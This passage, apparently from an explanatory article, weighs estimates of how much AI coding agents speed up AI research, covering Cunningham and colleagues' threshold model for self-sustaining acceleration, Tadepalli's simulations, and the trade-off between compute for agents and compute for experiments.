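All of these figures are self-reported, and companies that sell coding models benefit from impressive numbers. OpenAI reported only how much the share grew. Since a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, and it may still be small. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because an AI system can write more code than a problem needs. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. They also cite a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

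Even a true fourfold gain would not make research four times as fast, because it would be like having four times as many researchers with the same chips for experiments. With equal weights, research effort would rise 2.3-fold at an elasticity of 2.58 and 1.9-fold at 0.89. At an elasticity of 0, it would not rise at all, because the agents would produce ideas and code faster than the laboratory could test them.

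Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI's contribution is already large enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips or more people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. From earlier estimates, they assume that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort and that the index responds to better algorithms with a strength of 6.5. Progress then keeps accelerating by itself if

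1 × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

so each point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9 percent (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). With a twofold gain, the top of METR's range, each point added only about 4 percent.

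By this rough calculation, AI systems help their developers but cannot yet replace growth in compute and staff. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the model is uncertain and that the gain per point seems to be rising. Another reason their 9 percent figure is generous is that it treats a gain in people's productivity as a gain in the whole research effort, which also depends on experiments.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a different model and reaches a less settled conclusion. In that paper, Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. When AI takes over another task, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to spread them more thinly, unless the AI comes to need less computing power. In 80 percent of his simulations, the computing power needed to run AI researchers was a tighter limit than the range of tasks they could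 do. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of the simulations, although he warns against reading this as a probability. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of that could still stop an acceleration that the model allows.

AI research labour strengthens the case for hardware spending, because a laboratory that loses engineers to a chip programme might gain enough computing power to run AI agents that do some of the same work. But those agents need chips that the laboratory also uses for experiments and paying customers. Moving chips from experiments to agents gives it more research labour but leaves fewer chips for testing the results. Anthropic does not publish how it makes this choice, and its research figure includes its own use of Claude, so outsiders cannot tell how much it spends on AI labour.

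Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could measure how well compute replaces researchers by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of both and comparing the results, but they admit that this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of moving people around would cost less. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but managers know better than outsiders whether their teams are waiting for chips.
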